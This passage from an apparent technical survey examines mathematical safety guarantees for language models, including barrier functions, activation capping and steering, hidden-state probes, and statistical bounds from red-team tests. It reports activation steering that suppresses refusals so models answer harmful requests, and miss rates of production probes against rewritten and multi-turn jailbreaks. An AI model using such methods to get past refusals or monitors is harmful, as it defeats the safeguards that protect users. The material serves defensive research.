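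A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, but the grid only has to cover the ten probabilities because the constant L_f accounts for all possible changes to the image. Even so, a grid with spacing 1/40 needed 41.3 million points. A grid with spacing 1/20 needed 367,000, but its cells were too large to certify anything. On the finer grid, CROWN took 240 seconds, while using Lipschitz constants took 2.8 seconds and certified 33.46% of images.

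The faster method may be unsound as described. Huang and colleagues assume that the velocity changes no faster than the state, because the network's layers preserve length. But the filter's lower limit on the velocity changes about twice as fast as the state, so the rate they assume seems too low wherever the filter is active. The CROWN results use separate bounds for the filter, so they avoid this problem.

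### Invariance propagation: the weights as control input

FI-ODE certifies a network before it runs. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, instead correct the network while it runs, and the control input can be the network's own weights. Suppose the last layer is linear, so that dx/dt = Θ·z(x), where x is the output, z(x) contains the activations entering the last layer, and Θ is the matrix of weights. If the output must satisfy b(x) ≥ 0, the barrier condition is

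∇b(x)·Θ·z(x) ≥ −α·b(x).

This condition is linear in Θ, however complicated z is. It turns the constraint on the output into a constraint on the weights, and a quadratic program finds the permitted weights closest to the trained ones. For example, take a single weight Θ = 1 with z = 2, b = 1 − x, x = 0.5 and α = 1. The condition is then −2Θ ≥ −0.5, so the program temporarily lowers the weight to 0.25.

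If the program can change every weight in the last layer, the smallest correction is a multiple of ∇b·zᵀ, and its effect on the velocity is a multiple of ∇b. An ordinary safety filter would add the same term to the velocity. So for a linear output layer, changing the weights gives the same motion as steering the state directly. The two methods differ when the program can change only some of the weights, or weights in earlier layers.

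Weights in earlier layers affect the velocity non-linearly. To get a linear condition anyway, Xiao and colleagues let these weights change over time according to dΘ/dt = u and apply the barrier condition twice. They define

b₁ = db/dt + α₁·b

and require db₁/dt ≥ −α₂·b₁. The control u enters this requirement linearly. It keeps b₁ from becoming negative, and b₁ ≥ 0 is the usual barrier condition for b. But b₁ must also be non-negative at the start, so a state inside the safe set does not qualify if it is already heading for the boundary too fast.

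The same approach can edit the input instead of the weights. Xiao and colleagues tested the following networks.

| Task | Layer widths | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Following a spiral | 2, 50, 2 | Stay out of two discs |
| Modelling a convex function | 3, 50, 3 | Satisfy Jensen's inequality |
| Predicting the motion of simulated robots | 17, 64, 17 | Keep 17 variables within a range |
| Driving with lidar, a laser distance sensor | 2, 64, 256, 512, 206 | Overtake without a collision |

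On the spiral, the unmodified network entered a forbidden disc, with a barrier value of −0.031. With invariance propagation, the value stayed between 0.0002 and 0.003, and the prediction error fell from 0.51 to between 0.39 and 0.44. Changing six weights worked about as well as changing 100. In 100 driving tests with noisy lidar, the safety score, which is negative when there is a collision, rose from −17.26 to 1.83. The program changed the lidar readings until the network's steering commands were safe, whether or not this made the readings more accurate.

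These guarantees rely on information that is missing for language models. In the driving task, b is a formula for the distance between two vehicles, other sensors supply the vehicles' positions, and the car's equations of motion are known. Xiao and colleagues list the need for a known output constraint as a limitation, along with vanishing gradients in deeper networks and the need for smooth activation functions. Their proof assumes that the condition holds continuously, but they solve the quadratic program only once per solver step. Barrier values as small as 0.0002 leave little room for error between steps.

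### Controlling a transformer through its first token

To apply similar theorems to a transformer, theorists first replace its layers with a differential equation. A residual network with enough layers can follow a known equation closely, but showing that a network with learned weights follows one requires further conditions. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues review one result that assumes the best continuous weights vary smoothly with depth, and another that adds a training penalty for weights that change quickly between layers. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so these results do not show that a real transformer is close to any differential equation.

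Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, work with such a continuous transformer. They put an extra token in front of the prompt and let a controller move its hidden state y₁ as the computation proceeds through the layers. The other hidden states, y₂ to y_k, follow the usual attention and feed-forward equations. Normalisation keeps all of them on an ellipsoid. The model predicts the next token from the last state, y_k, so the safety condition concerns only that state:

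b = γ − T(y_k),

where T is a toxicity score and γ is the highest score allowed. The score may also depend on the prompt, which stays fixed during the pass.

The control changes y₁, this changes what the last token receives through attention, and only then does y_k change course. So u does not appear in db/dt, just as a driver's brakes do not immediately change the car's position. Silvestre and colleagues therefore apply the barrier condition twice, using b₁ as above. The coefficient of u in db₁/dt is −∇T·ψ, where the matrix ψ describes how the velocity of the last state changes with the first state. For a single attention head,

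ψ = a₁·U·(I + (y₁ − ȳ)·y_kᵀ·P).

Here a₁ is the last token's attention weight on the first, ȳ is the attention-weighted average of all the states, and U and P are matrices of trained weights. If ∇T·ψ is not zero, some u satisfies the condition, because u can be arbitrarily large.

Their theorem requires that T be twice continuously differentiable, that its gradient be non-zero on and outside the boundary of the safe set, and that ψ map onto every direction in which y_k can move. Almost any mild toxicity function then gives a control barrier function. To show that the requirement on ψ is usually met, they fix a state and treat the determinant of the matrix as a function of the weights. The determinant is analytic, meaning that it equals its own power series near every point, and it is not zero everywhere, since it is non-zero when P = 0 and U is the identity matrix. It is therefore zero only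 on a set of volume zero, so at each state almost every choice of weights meets the requirement.

### What "almost every" leaves out

The theorem needs ψ to have full rank at every relevant state for one fixed set of weights. The proof shows only that, at each fixed state, almost every set of weights gives ψ full rank. For example, if x is the state and a is the weight, then x − a is non-zero for almost every a at any fixed x, but whichever a is chosen, the expression is zero at x = a. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, point out this gap and treat full rank as an assumption to be verified for each trained model.

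Silvestre and colleagues also let U be any square matrix in their proof, but in Llama-3-8B, 32 attention heads share eight value matrices, each of which reduces the hidden state to 128 numbers. A change in the first token can affect the last token's velocity only through these 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers and the 32 sets of attention weights. So ψ has rank at most 1,056, while a state on the ellipsoid can move in 4,095 independent directions, and the full-rank assumption fails at every state of such a model. Control may still be possible because the filter only needs ∇T·ψ to be non-zero, but the theorem would need a different proof.

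A non-zero effect can also be too small to use. The matrix ψ is proportional to a₁, so if the last token spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, the required control is about 1,000 times as large as it would be if that token attended only to the first. Normalisation guarantees a positive lower bound on a₁, but the bound is too small to be useful. With d = 4,096, heads of width 128, and query and key matrices that do not lengthen vectors, attention scores can range from −362 to 362, so a₁ could be as small as about 10^(−314) divided by the number of tokens.

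The result covers one pass through the layers, starting from a state where both b and b₁ are non-negative, and an attacker's prompt might not produce such a state. After the pass, the model adds a randomly drawn token to the text, and the next pass must also start from a safe state. If the control moves the first token differently in each pass, every later token that attends to it changes too, so the model can no longer reuse stored results for earlier tokens. Silvestre and colleagues did not design a controller or test a model.

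### A strict safety margin

Under the barrier condition, a state may approach the boundary as closely as it likes, so a small modelling error can push it across. Singh and colleagues add a strict margin ε to the first-token method. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, which becomes infinite as b falls to ε:

V(b) = log(b / (b − ε)).

The controller has to bring V back toward its value at a chosen target clearance b_c, where b_c is larger than ε. In terms of b, this means

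db/dt ≥ β·(V(b) − V(b_c)) / |V′(b)|,

where β sets the speed of recovery. In their experiment, ε = 0.1, b_c = 0.3 and β = 2. At b = 0.2 the right-hand side is about 0.12, so b has to rise at least that fast. At b = 0.4 it is about −0.28, so b may fall, though not faster than that. Singh and colleagues prove that b never drops below b_c or its starting value, whichever is lower. Since V stays finite, b also never reaches ε.

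The proof keeps the continuous transformer and the smooth toxicity score. It also requires that

- ψ has full rank and ∇T is non-zero throughout an operating region, and the state stays in that region
- the control is unlimited in size and updated continuously
- b starts above ε and is already changing at the required rate.

Any smooth score on an ellipsoid has a maximum and a minimum, where its gradient is zero, so the operating region cannot be the whole state space. The required control grows without limit near these points.

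Singh and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with two tokens and one attention head. Each token moves on a circle, so the complete state consists of two angles. In 150 runs, the median of the smallest b in each run was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for the first-token method without a margin. No run crossed the toxicity threshold with either method, but two of the 150 runs (1.3%) fell below the margin, which should be impossible under the theorem. Singh and colleagues suggest that the cause is the simulation's finite time step, since the condition changes very rapidly near the margin, but they did not repeat the runs with smaller steps.

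The margin also increased the typical size of the control by a factor of 56, from 0.43 to 24.2. When an adversary could disturb the control by up to 0.1, 18% of runs crossed the threshold with the margin and 55% without it. When the limit was 0.2, 65% crossed with the margin and 78% without it.

Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees do not apply to deployed language models, because they do not model separate layers, rounding errors or the random choice of tokens. They also leave converting a pretrained model such as GPT-2 to future work. Activation capping has a trivial proof and runs on models with tens of billions of parameters because it overwrites the state it constrains. The first-token method has to change that state through the network's own attention, and most of its assumptions come from this requirement.

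### What becomes expensive at d = 4,096

Projecting a hidden state with 4,096 entries onto a half-space takes about 16,000 additions and multiplications. Finding the gradient of a neural barrier takes only a few times as much computation as evaluating the barrier once. Both calculations involve only the state the model has just produced, so the amount of computation grows slowly with d.

A certificate for the network's own dynamics has to cover every state on the boundary. In 4,096 dimensions, a grid with only two values per coordinate has 2^4096 points, or about 10^1233, which is far too many to check. Restricting the problem to 64 dimensions would still leave 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. The bound for each cell also has to hold over a greater distance in high dimensions. If neighbouring grid points are a distance r apart, the farthest point in a cell is √d·r/2 from the nearest grid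 point, which is 0.87r for the segway (d = 3) but 32r for d = 4,096.

Verification programs such as CROWN can avoid the grid by bounding the network over a large region at once, but the bounds become looser as the region grows. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, a simple program that treats the two copies of x in x − x as independent will bound the result between −2 and 2. CROWN tracks some of these dependencies, but it still replaces curves with straight lines at each layer. High dimension can make bounds wide even when they are exact. Suppose a neuron adds up 4,096 inputs, each with weight 1/64, so that the weight vector has length 1. If each input is uncertain by 0.01, the output is uncertain by 0.64, and this uncertainty passes to the next layer.

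Computing exact bounds is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Huang and colleagues say exact solvers often require too much computation for practical use. Faster programs such as CROWN certify only true statements, but may fail to certify some of them.

If the barrier is a neural network, a verifier also has to find the boundary. Huang and colleagues could place their grid efficiently because they had a formula for the boundary, which was either an ellipsoid or a set of ties between probabilities. There is generally no such formula for the set where a learned barrier equals zero. Huang and colleagues review earlier work that certified learned functions for control systems with logic solvers, Lipschitz constants or integer programming. Several of these certificates cover only linear controllers, and one covers a neural approximation of the system rather than the system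 itself.

In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) accept a weaker certificate to gain speed. Their neural network predicts the states from which a mobile robot can reach a safe region in time without hitting an obstacle. An exact solver can handle the three state variables, two for position and one for direction, but it is too slow to rerun each time the robot discovers an obstacle.

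To certify the predicted set, they draw random states from it and simulate the robot's recovery from each, allowing for the worst disturbance. They then shrink the set until the failure rate is acceptably low. The number of samples they need depends on the failure rate and confidence they want, not on the number of dimensions. But the result only limits the share of states in the set from which recovery fails, while invariance requires that recovery succeed from every state. An attacker who can choose the starting state could deliberately pick one from which recovery fails.

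## What a constraint on activations says about the output

A proof that the hidden state stays in its safe set helps a language model's users only if every hidden state in the set leads to acceptable text, because users see only the text. A version of this problem arises in robotics, where some controllers work with a compressed description of a robot instead of its full state. Control theorists have derived conditions under which a guarantee about the compressed description also holds for the robot.

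### When a latent set is safe

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers an encoder E that turns the real state x of a system into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state z = E(x). The paper assumes that the unsafe real states are known and defines the latent safe set as all z for which no unsafe x has E(x) = z.

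If E(x) lies in the latent safe set, x is safe. A safe x can still fall outside the set, because the definition excludes any z that the encoder gives to both a safe state and an unsafe one. For example, if two cars have to keep apart and the encoder records only the position of the first, the latent safe set is empty, because the second car could be too close wherever the first one is.

The proof also needs a model of how z moves. Let F(z) be the predicted next latent state. Let ε be the largest distance between this prediction and the encoding of the real next state, over all the real states that the proof has to cover. Suppose b satisfies the discrete barrier condition when z moves according to F, and let L be the fastest rate at which b changes with distance. In the real system, it then satisfies

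b(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·b(now) − L·ε.

If b(now) is −L·ε/γ, the right-hand side is also −L·ε/γ. The real states with b(E(x)) ≥ −L·ε/γ therefore form an invariant set. They are all safe if every latent state with b ≥ −L·ε/γ belongs to the latent safe set, so the designer has to place the boundary b = 0 far enough inside the latent safe set to leave this margin. In continuous time, α replaces γ.

Lutkus and colleagues simulated two cars that had to stay at least 4.5 units apart. The real state has six numbers, the position and heading of each car. The encoder reduces these to three, the position of one car relative to the other and the controlled car's heading. An unmodelled disturbance could change that car's velocity by up to 1, so ε = 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so they set the barrier at a distance of 5. The disturbance always pushed the cars toward each other, but the controlled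 car reached its goal without violating the limit.

In this example the encoder is a simple formula. A second experiment, on stability, used a learned encoder that reduced the four state variables of a cart balancing a pole to two. Lutkus and colleagues could only estimate the constants for that experiment on a grid covering part of the state space, and they acknowledge that this does not rigorously verify the system.

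### Texts as the real states

For a language model, the real state is the text so far, and the layers up to the edited one act as the encoder. Nikolaou and others proved that, for almost every choice of weights, this encoder maps different prompts to different hidden states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* builds on this proof.

However, different hidden states can still be very close together, and the margin requires some distance. The hidden state of an unsafe text must have b below −L·ε/γ, and b can change by at most L per unit of distance. Every state with b ≥ 0 must therefore be more than ε/γ away from any such state. None of the steering methods discussed so far comes with a measurement of this distance.

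A more basic difficulty is that the definition starts from the set of unsafe real states. A formula for the distance between two cars completely describes this set in their case, but for text researchers have only labeled samples. A boundary fitted to those samples can be wrong elsewhere, as when a cap calibrated in English excludes the default assistant in other languages.

Even a boundary that is rarely wrong can fail often over a long response. Suppose a classifier passes 0.1% of unsafe hidden states as safe, and a response contains 500 unsafe states. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

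1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

Errors at neighbouring tokens are unlikely to be independent, because the hidden states share most of their context. If the classifier always missed either all 500 states or none, the chance of at least one miss would be only 0.1%. However the errors depend on each other, that chance cannot exceed 500 × 0.1% = 50%. Guaranteeing that it is at most 0.1% under any dependence would require a per-token error rate of at most two in a million. These calculations also assume typical text, not adversarial prompts.

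A single missed unsafe state breaks an invariance guarantee, but a detector that stops the response has to catch only one. If its errors are independent, a detector that misses half of all unsafe states will miss ten in a row less than once in a thousand times. However, false alarms become more likely as responses get longer. If each harmless token independently has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, the detector will interrupt 39% of harmless 500-token responses.

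### Later layers can restore what an edit removed

Even if the classifier is right about a hidden state, later layers can change what that state leads to. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's addition to the residual stream and the next layer's, averaged over about 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia-based documents. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers' additions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. If the two additions have equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels 20% of the first.

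Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a cosine below −0.1. The pattern appeared during pretraining and was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it is not inherent in the transformer architecture. Changing the strength of one layer's addition changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

An edit made between two layers could meet the same resistance, depending on its direction. Patrawala and colleagues found a group of directions that the next layer cancels almost completely and a smaller group that it reinforces. They suggest these corrections help explain why steering often needs very large edits. The corrections were strongest in the first two-thirds of each network. The best layers for capping the Assistant Axis began about 70% of the way up in both Qwen and Llama, which fits this pattern, though nobody has tested the connection.

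In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added concept vectors to the hidden states of one sentence out of ten and asked Llama-3.1-8B which sentence they had changed. The model identified the sentence correctly up to 88% of the time when they edited layer 2, but did no better than chance when they edited layers beyond the eighth. Their explanation is that the residual stream recovers from the disturbance as later layers run, and a late edit leaves too few layers for the model to process the signal before it fades.

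Networks can also restore a function after researchers remove the components that normally perform it. In a well-known circuit that works out which person in a sentence receives something, backup heads take over when researchers disable the attention heads that copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether any comparable damage activates the same backups. Removing the true set of primary heads identified the backups with a score of about 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of a particular function. An editor that removes one representation of a harmful request may likewise leave a second route to the same answer.

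Part of this recovery comes from normalisation, which rescales whatever remains. For example, normalising (3, 4) gives about (0.85, 1.13). If an editor first sets the 3 to zero, the result is about (0, 1.41), so the untouched entry is 25% larger than it would have been without the edit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the normalisation factors fixed and found an even clearer signal from the backups, so rescaling is not the whole explanation.

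Experiments that delete components may exaggerate how much networks repair themselves. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures how the effect of a deletion varies with the size of the disturbance it causes. Setting a component to zero can put it outside its normal range, so a later layer may be reacting to an unusual input instead of replacing missing information. Caps and projections make smaller edits than deletions, so these results may not fully apply to them.

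A model can also recover from steering as it generates successive tokens. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from their assigned task. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off an answer, generated a statement that it was wrong and returned to the task, even though the edit was still in place at the steered layer. These explicit recoveries occurred at a rate of 3.8%, and less often in smaller models. Switching off 26 sparse autoencoder features reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this resistance could protect a model from malicious steering or interfere with steering meant to make it safer.

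### Hidden states that no prompt produces

In the two-car example, the controller moves a real car, which changes the latent state. An activation editor changes the latent state directly, without changing the text. The edited vector is then no longer the encoding of the current text, and *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that it is almost certainly not the encoding of any other text either.

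A model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, so it has only finitely many prompts, and these produce finitely many hidden states in the continuous space at a given layer. The proof uses the squared distance between the steered state for one prompt and the ordinary state for another, as a function of the model's weights. For common architectures this function is analytic, so, like the determinant in the proof for the first-token method, it is zero only on a set of volume zero unless it is zero everywhere. The two states therefore coincide with probability zero when the weights are initialized randomly, and this remains true after a finite number of training steps.

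A steering vector computed from the model's own activations also depends on the weights, so the proof treats it as part of the same function. The proof then gives weights for which the distance is not zero. An adversary could choose a vector that makes the two states match at one token, but another theorem shows that they almost surely differ again at the next.

The theorem concerns vectors added at every token, but a simpler argument covers capping. A capped state has a component of exactly τ along the chosen direction. Ordinary prompts produce only finitely many values of this component, so a threshold chosen independently of those values will almost never match any of them.

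Under the definition of Lutkus and colleagues, a vector that no text produces counts as safe because it is not the encoding of an unsafe text, even if the model then writes something harmful from it. The definition works for cars because every latent state in the proof comes from a real state. The safety of an edited hidden state depends on what the remaining layers and the decoding rule do with it, which the labels of ordinary texts do not directly measure.

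The lack of an exact match would not matter if a nearly identical natural state behaved in the same way. A new prompt also produces a hidden state absent from the training data, and classifiers often handle new prompts well. The theorem does not cover states that are merely close, or the rounding of activations to a few bits. In experiments on three small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position recovered the original prompt from ordinary hidden states. For steered states, it failed at the first token for every prompt in every model, and the nearest candidates were far away. Results were similar for one of the models with its weights rounded to four bits.

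The researchers then rebuilt a prompt from the nearest tokens anyway. This usually recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it normally would. When asked for a program to break into a secure network, Llama-3.2-1B began to write one under steering that suppressed refusals, but it refused the prompt rebuilt from the steered states. A classifier trained on natural states could easily give the steered states the same label as the closest natural states that the search found, even though only the steered states led to compliance.

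The search covered only prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer prompts, the researchers put up to 64 examples of harmful answers before a request. With enough examples the model complied, but its hidden states moved farther from the steered ones, so prompting and steering seem to produce compliance in different ways.

How much this weakens a learned boundary depends on whether the editor acts at one layer or several. If it edits only one layer, the layers below compute the next token's hidden state from the text alone. At every token, the classifier at that layer therefore receives a state the unedited model would produce for the same text, though the text may be unusual. It extrapolates only when it scores the edited vector. If the editor acts at several layers, as activation capping does, every edited layer after the first receives input that an earlier edit may already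 have changed.

An attacker who can only supply text cannot produce a steered state, so a harmful response to steering does not prove that a prompt can draw the same response. For example, one version of Llama-3-8B was trained to withstand disturbances to its hidden states. Forcing its answers to begin with "Here" never made it comply with harmful requests, but steering did so 91% of the time.

### Changes in other directions

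An edit along one direction also changes every feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. Hahami and colleagues injected unrelated concept vectors into the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which made the model more inclined to say "yes" whatever the question. Their strongest injection moved the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" toward "yes" by 3.22 when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and by 3.19 when they asked whether the model had detected an injection.

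Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a method called COAST that chooses the edit with the smallest expected side effects. If an edit moves the state from h to x, its effect on a feature with direction f is f·(x − h). Averaging the square of this effect over all features gives

damage = (x − h)ᵀ·Σ·(x − h),

where Σ is the average of f·fᵀ. Nobody can list all the features, so COAST estimates Σ from ordinary activations, as the average of h·hᵀ. Moving the state in a direction that ordinary activations use heavily then counts as more damaging. COAST looks for the x with the least damage among all vectors that have the same length as h and a chosen cosine similarity with the target direction.

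The calculation is easier without the fixed length. Suppose the target direction is (0.8, 0.6), the edit must raise the component along it by 1, and Σ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The shortest edit, which activation capping would make, is (0.8, 0.6), with damage 4·0.64 + 0.36 = 2.92. The least damaging edit is about (0.38, 1.15), with damage 1.92. It is longer, but it mostly changes the second coordinate, where a change of a given size does less damage.

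Changes to the second coordinate do less expected damage because ordinary activations vary less in it, so the least damaging edit also takes the state further from where ordinary activations lie. If the activations average zero, their standard deviations in the two coordinates are 2 and 1. In units of these standard deviations, the shortest edit moves the state by 0.72 and the least damaging one by 1.17. Reducing the expected side effects can therefore make the edited state more unusual, and a boundary fitted to natural activations is least reliable for unusual states.

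The experiments tested ways of steering four chat models to stop refusing harmful requests. At the same rate of success, COAST kept up to 20% more accuracy on general tasks than adding a fixed vector. Up to 30% more attacks succeeded with COAST than with Angular Steering, which rotates the state within a fixed plane. Comparing COAST with Slerp is a better test of the weighting, because Slerp rotates the state toward the target direction and is equivalent to COAST with all directions weighted equally. The table gives percentages averaged over different steering strengths.

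| Model | Attack success: Slerp | Attack success: COAST | Accuracy: Slerp | Accuracy: COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |

The differences are small, so most of COAST's advantage over adding a vector probably comes from something it shares with Slerp, such as preserving the length of the state. COAST slowed generation by 0.9% to 4%.

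On Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between the damage measure and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But the researchers obtained these points by varying the steering strength, and a stronger edit tends to increase the damage and lower the accuracy, so even a simple measure of edit size might correlate strongly with accuracy. An average over features is also the wrong quantity for a safety guarantee, because an edit with little average damage can still cause a large change in a rare feature that matters for safety.

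### Evidence from classifiers in production

Tran and colleagues do not claim that BarrierSteer guarantees safe text in the worst case. They explain that their data cover only a tiny part of the possible responses, and that later layers and decoding can still produce unsafe text from a state the classifier labels safe. They argue that an approximate safe set is still useful, and cite evidence that hidden-state classifiers can help protect leading models in production.

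That evidence comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which trained a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe reads all layers at once, so it can also pick up information that later layers restore. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real user conversations, the probe was nearly as robust to attacks as separate language models trained to classify conversations. Those models' errors were also more independent of the probe's errors than of each other's, so combining a probe with a classifier model improved robustness and reduced costs.

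In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that now protect Gemini's users. The next table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an ordinary language model on the same prompts. The first two columns give the percentage of harmless prompts flagged, and the others the percentage of attacks missed. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

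| Classifier | Short, harmless | Long, harmless | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 70.48 | 47.56 |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 1.12 | 82.14 | 0.0 | 20.85 | 7.61 | 38.52 |
| Probe using the highest average over ten tokens | 0.7 | 1.23 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 42.46 |
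| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 8.74 | 20.65 |

The first two probes fail on long prompts. Averaging over a million tokens hides a short harmful request, and if the probe uses the highest scores instead, any harmless token can cause a false alarm. The third probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, computes weighted averages within short windows and uses the highest one. It largely avoids both problems, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

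Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold that tolerates some missed attacks, whereas an invariance proof allows no violations. Because attacks are rare in real traffic, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The selected probe still missed 42.46% of the attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. They also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty was large, and cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash for every prompt.

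These results support the claim that a learned boundary separates many harmful prompts from harmless ones. They are much weaker evidence about steering, because a detector does not change the activations. Steering can become less effective if later layers undo the edit or if the edited state is unlike those the model normally produces. Detection avoids both problems because the system checks an unedited state and can then withhold the answer. The evidence that pushing a state across the boundary makes the text safer comes from experiments like those on BarrierSteer, which sharply reduced the success of static attacks on open models. Tran and colleagues say BarrierSteer is not ready for production and would first need tests on the hidden states of leading models and at the scale of real deployments.

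Detection is not yet routine. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) reports that probes can score every token as the model generates it, early enough to interrupt a harmful answer partway through. But it lists three problems that keep probes from wide adoption. One is the computing overhead, unless developers build the probes into the software that runs the model. Another is accuracy, because legitimate security work and attacks can look very similar.

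## Statistical bounds and adversarial tests

Nobody has proved that every hidden state in a learned safe set leads a trained language model to harmless text. Testing can support a weaker claim, an upper bound on how often failures occur. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray obtained such a bound for a mobile robot. The bound can be mathematically exact, but it applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs.

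### What zero failures show

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is close to 3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. For example, ruling out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean prompts.

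In the tests of BarrierSteer on Gemma-2-9B, none of the nine static attacks succeeded on any of the 80 held-out behaviours. With one prompt per attack and behaviour, that makes 720 trials without a success. This would give an upper limit of 3/720, or 0.42%, on the success rate if the trials were independent, but they were not. A barrier that blocks one request for a phishing email will probably block most other versions of it, so each attack after the first adds less information. In the extreme case where all nine attacks always succeed or fail together, there are only 80 independent trials, and the limit is 3.7%.

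When trials within a group are partly correlated, survey statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of trials per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 9 and ρ = 0.3, the 720 trials are equivalent to about 212 independent trials, which gives a limit of 1.4%. Adding more prompts for the same behaviours lowers the limit only slightly. The published success rates for three of the attacks come in steps of 0.25%, which suggests that Tran and colleagues used 400 prompts for each of those attacks. Even then, the limit would still be 3.7% if trials within each group were perfectly correlated.

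These figures apply only to the nine attack methods tested. Those methods were not a random sample of all possible ones, and the barriers had been trained on prompts from the same nine. Even with a random sample of nine, finding no successful method would show only that at most 28% of all methods work.

Clean results are also weak evidence about rare harms. Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, so someone who thought the two equally likely would still give the higher one a 43% probability. If the higher rate were below about 1 in 72,000 and the lower one half that, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds.

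### Bounds for learned reachable sets

A learned safe set usually contains some mistakes, so a useful bound has to allow for failures. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, provide one for sets that a neural network predicts to be safe. From N states drawn independently from the set, they count the k from which the learned controller fails in simulation. They then choose a small β and find an ε for which

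Σ_(i=0 to k) C(N,i)·ε^i·(1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is ε. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − β over the random draw, at most a share ε of the set is unsafe. When k = 0, the sum is (1−ε)^N, and β = 0.05 gives the 3/n rule again.

Lin and Bansal derive this result in two ways, using scenario optimisation and conformal prediction. Scenario optimisation requires a condition to hold on a random sample instead of on all possible cases, and bounds the share of cases that still violate it. Conformal prediction ranks a new score among the scores of earlier examples. Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction, the usual version, can be reduced to scenario optimisation.

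Their main example has three cars that must not collide, with nine state variables, too many for a conventional grid. They simulated 3,684,118 starting states and set β to 10⁻¹⁶. Requiring a set with no observed failures gave 99.999% safety. Allowing 731 failures lowered this to 99.974% but increased the certified volume by 45%. Because β is so small, testing a thousand candidate sets still keeps the chance of a false guarantee to at most 10⁻¹³.

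The bound can't improve a poor set. In a task where a rocket had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no part of the learned set met a limit of ε = 10⁻⁴. After Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes, a sizeable part of the new set met it.

Bansal also co-wrote the work on BRT-Align, which learns a set in activation space. A bound of this kind could be computed for that set. A tester would draw prompts at random and count the responses that the value function rates as safe but that are offensive. If 20 of 10,000 responses rated safe were offensive, the upper bound on the rate of such errors would be 0.29% with 95% confidence. Sampling prompts makes more sense than sampling vectors, because a vector drawn uniformly from a region of activation space will almost never resemble one that text produces.

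### Calibrating a threshold on activations

Conformal methods can also set the threshold for a score computed from hidden states. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, did this for probes on language models, including agents. Calibration uses independent cases that lack the property the probe should detect. If the threshold is the highest score among at least 59 such cases, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, 29 cases are enough for a 10% limit. With more cases, a lower threshold can meet the same limit.

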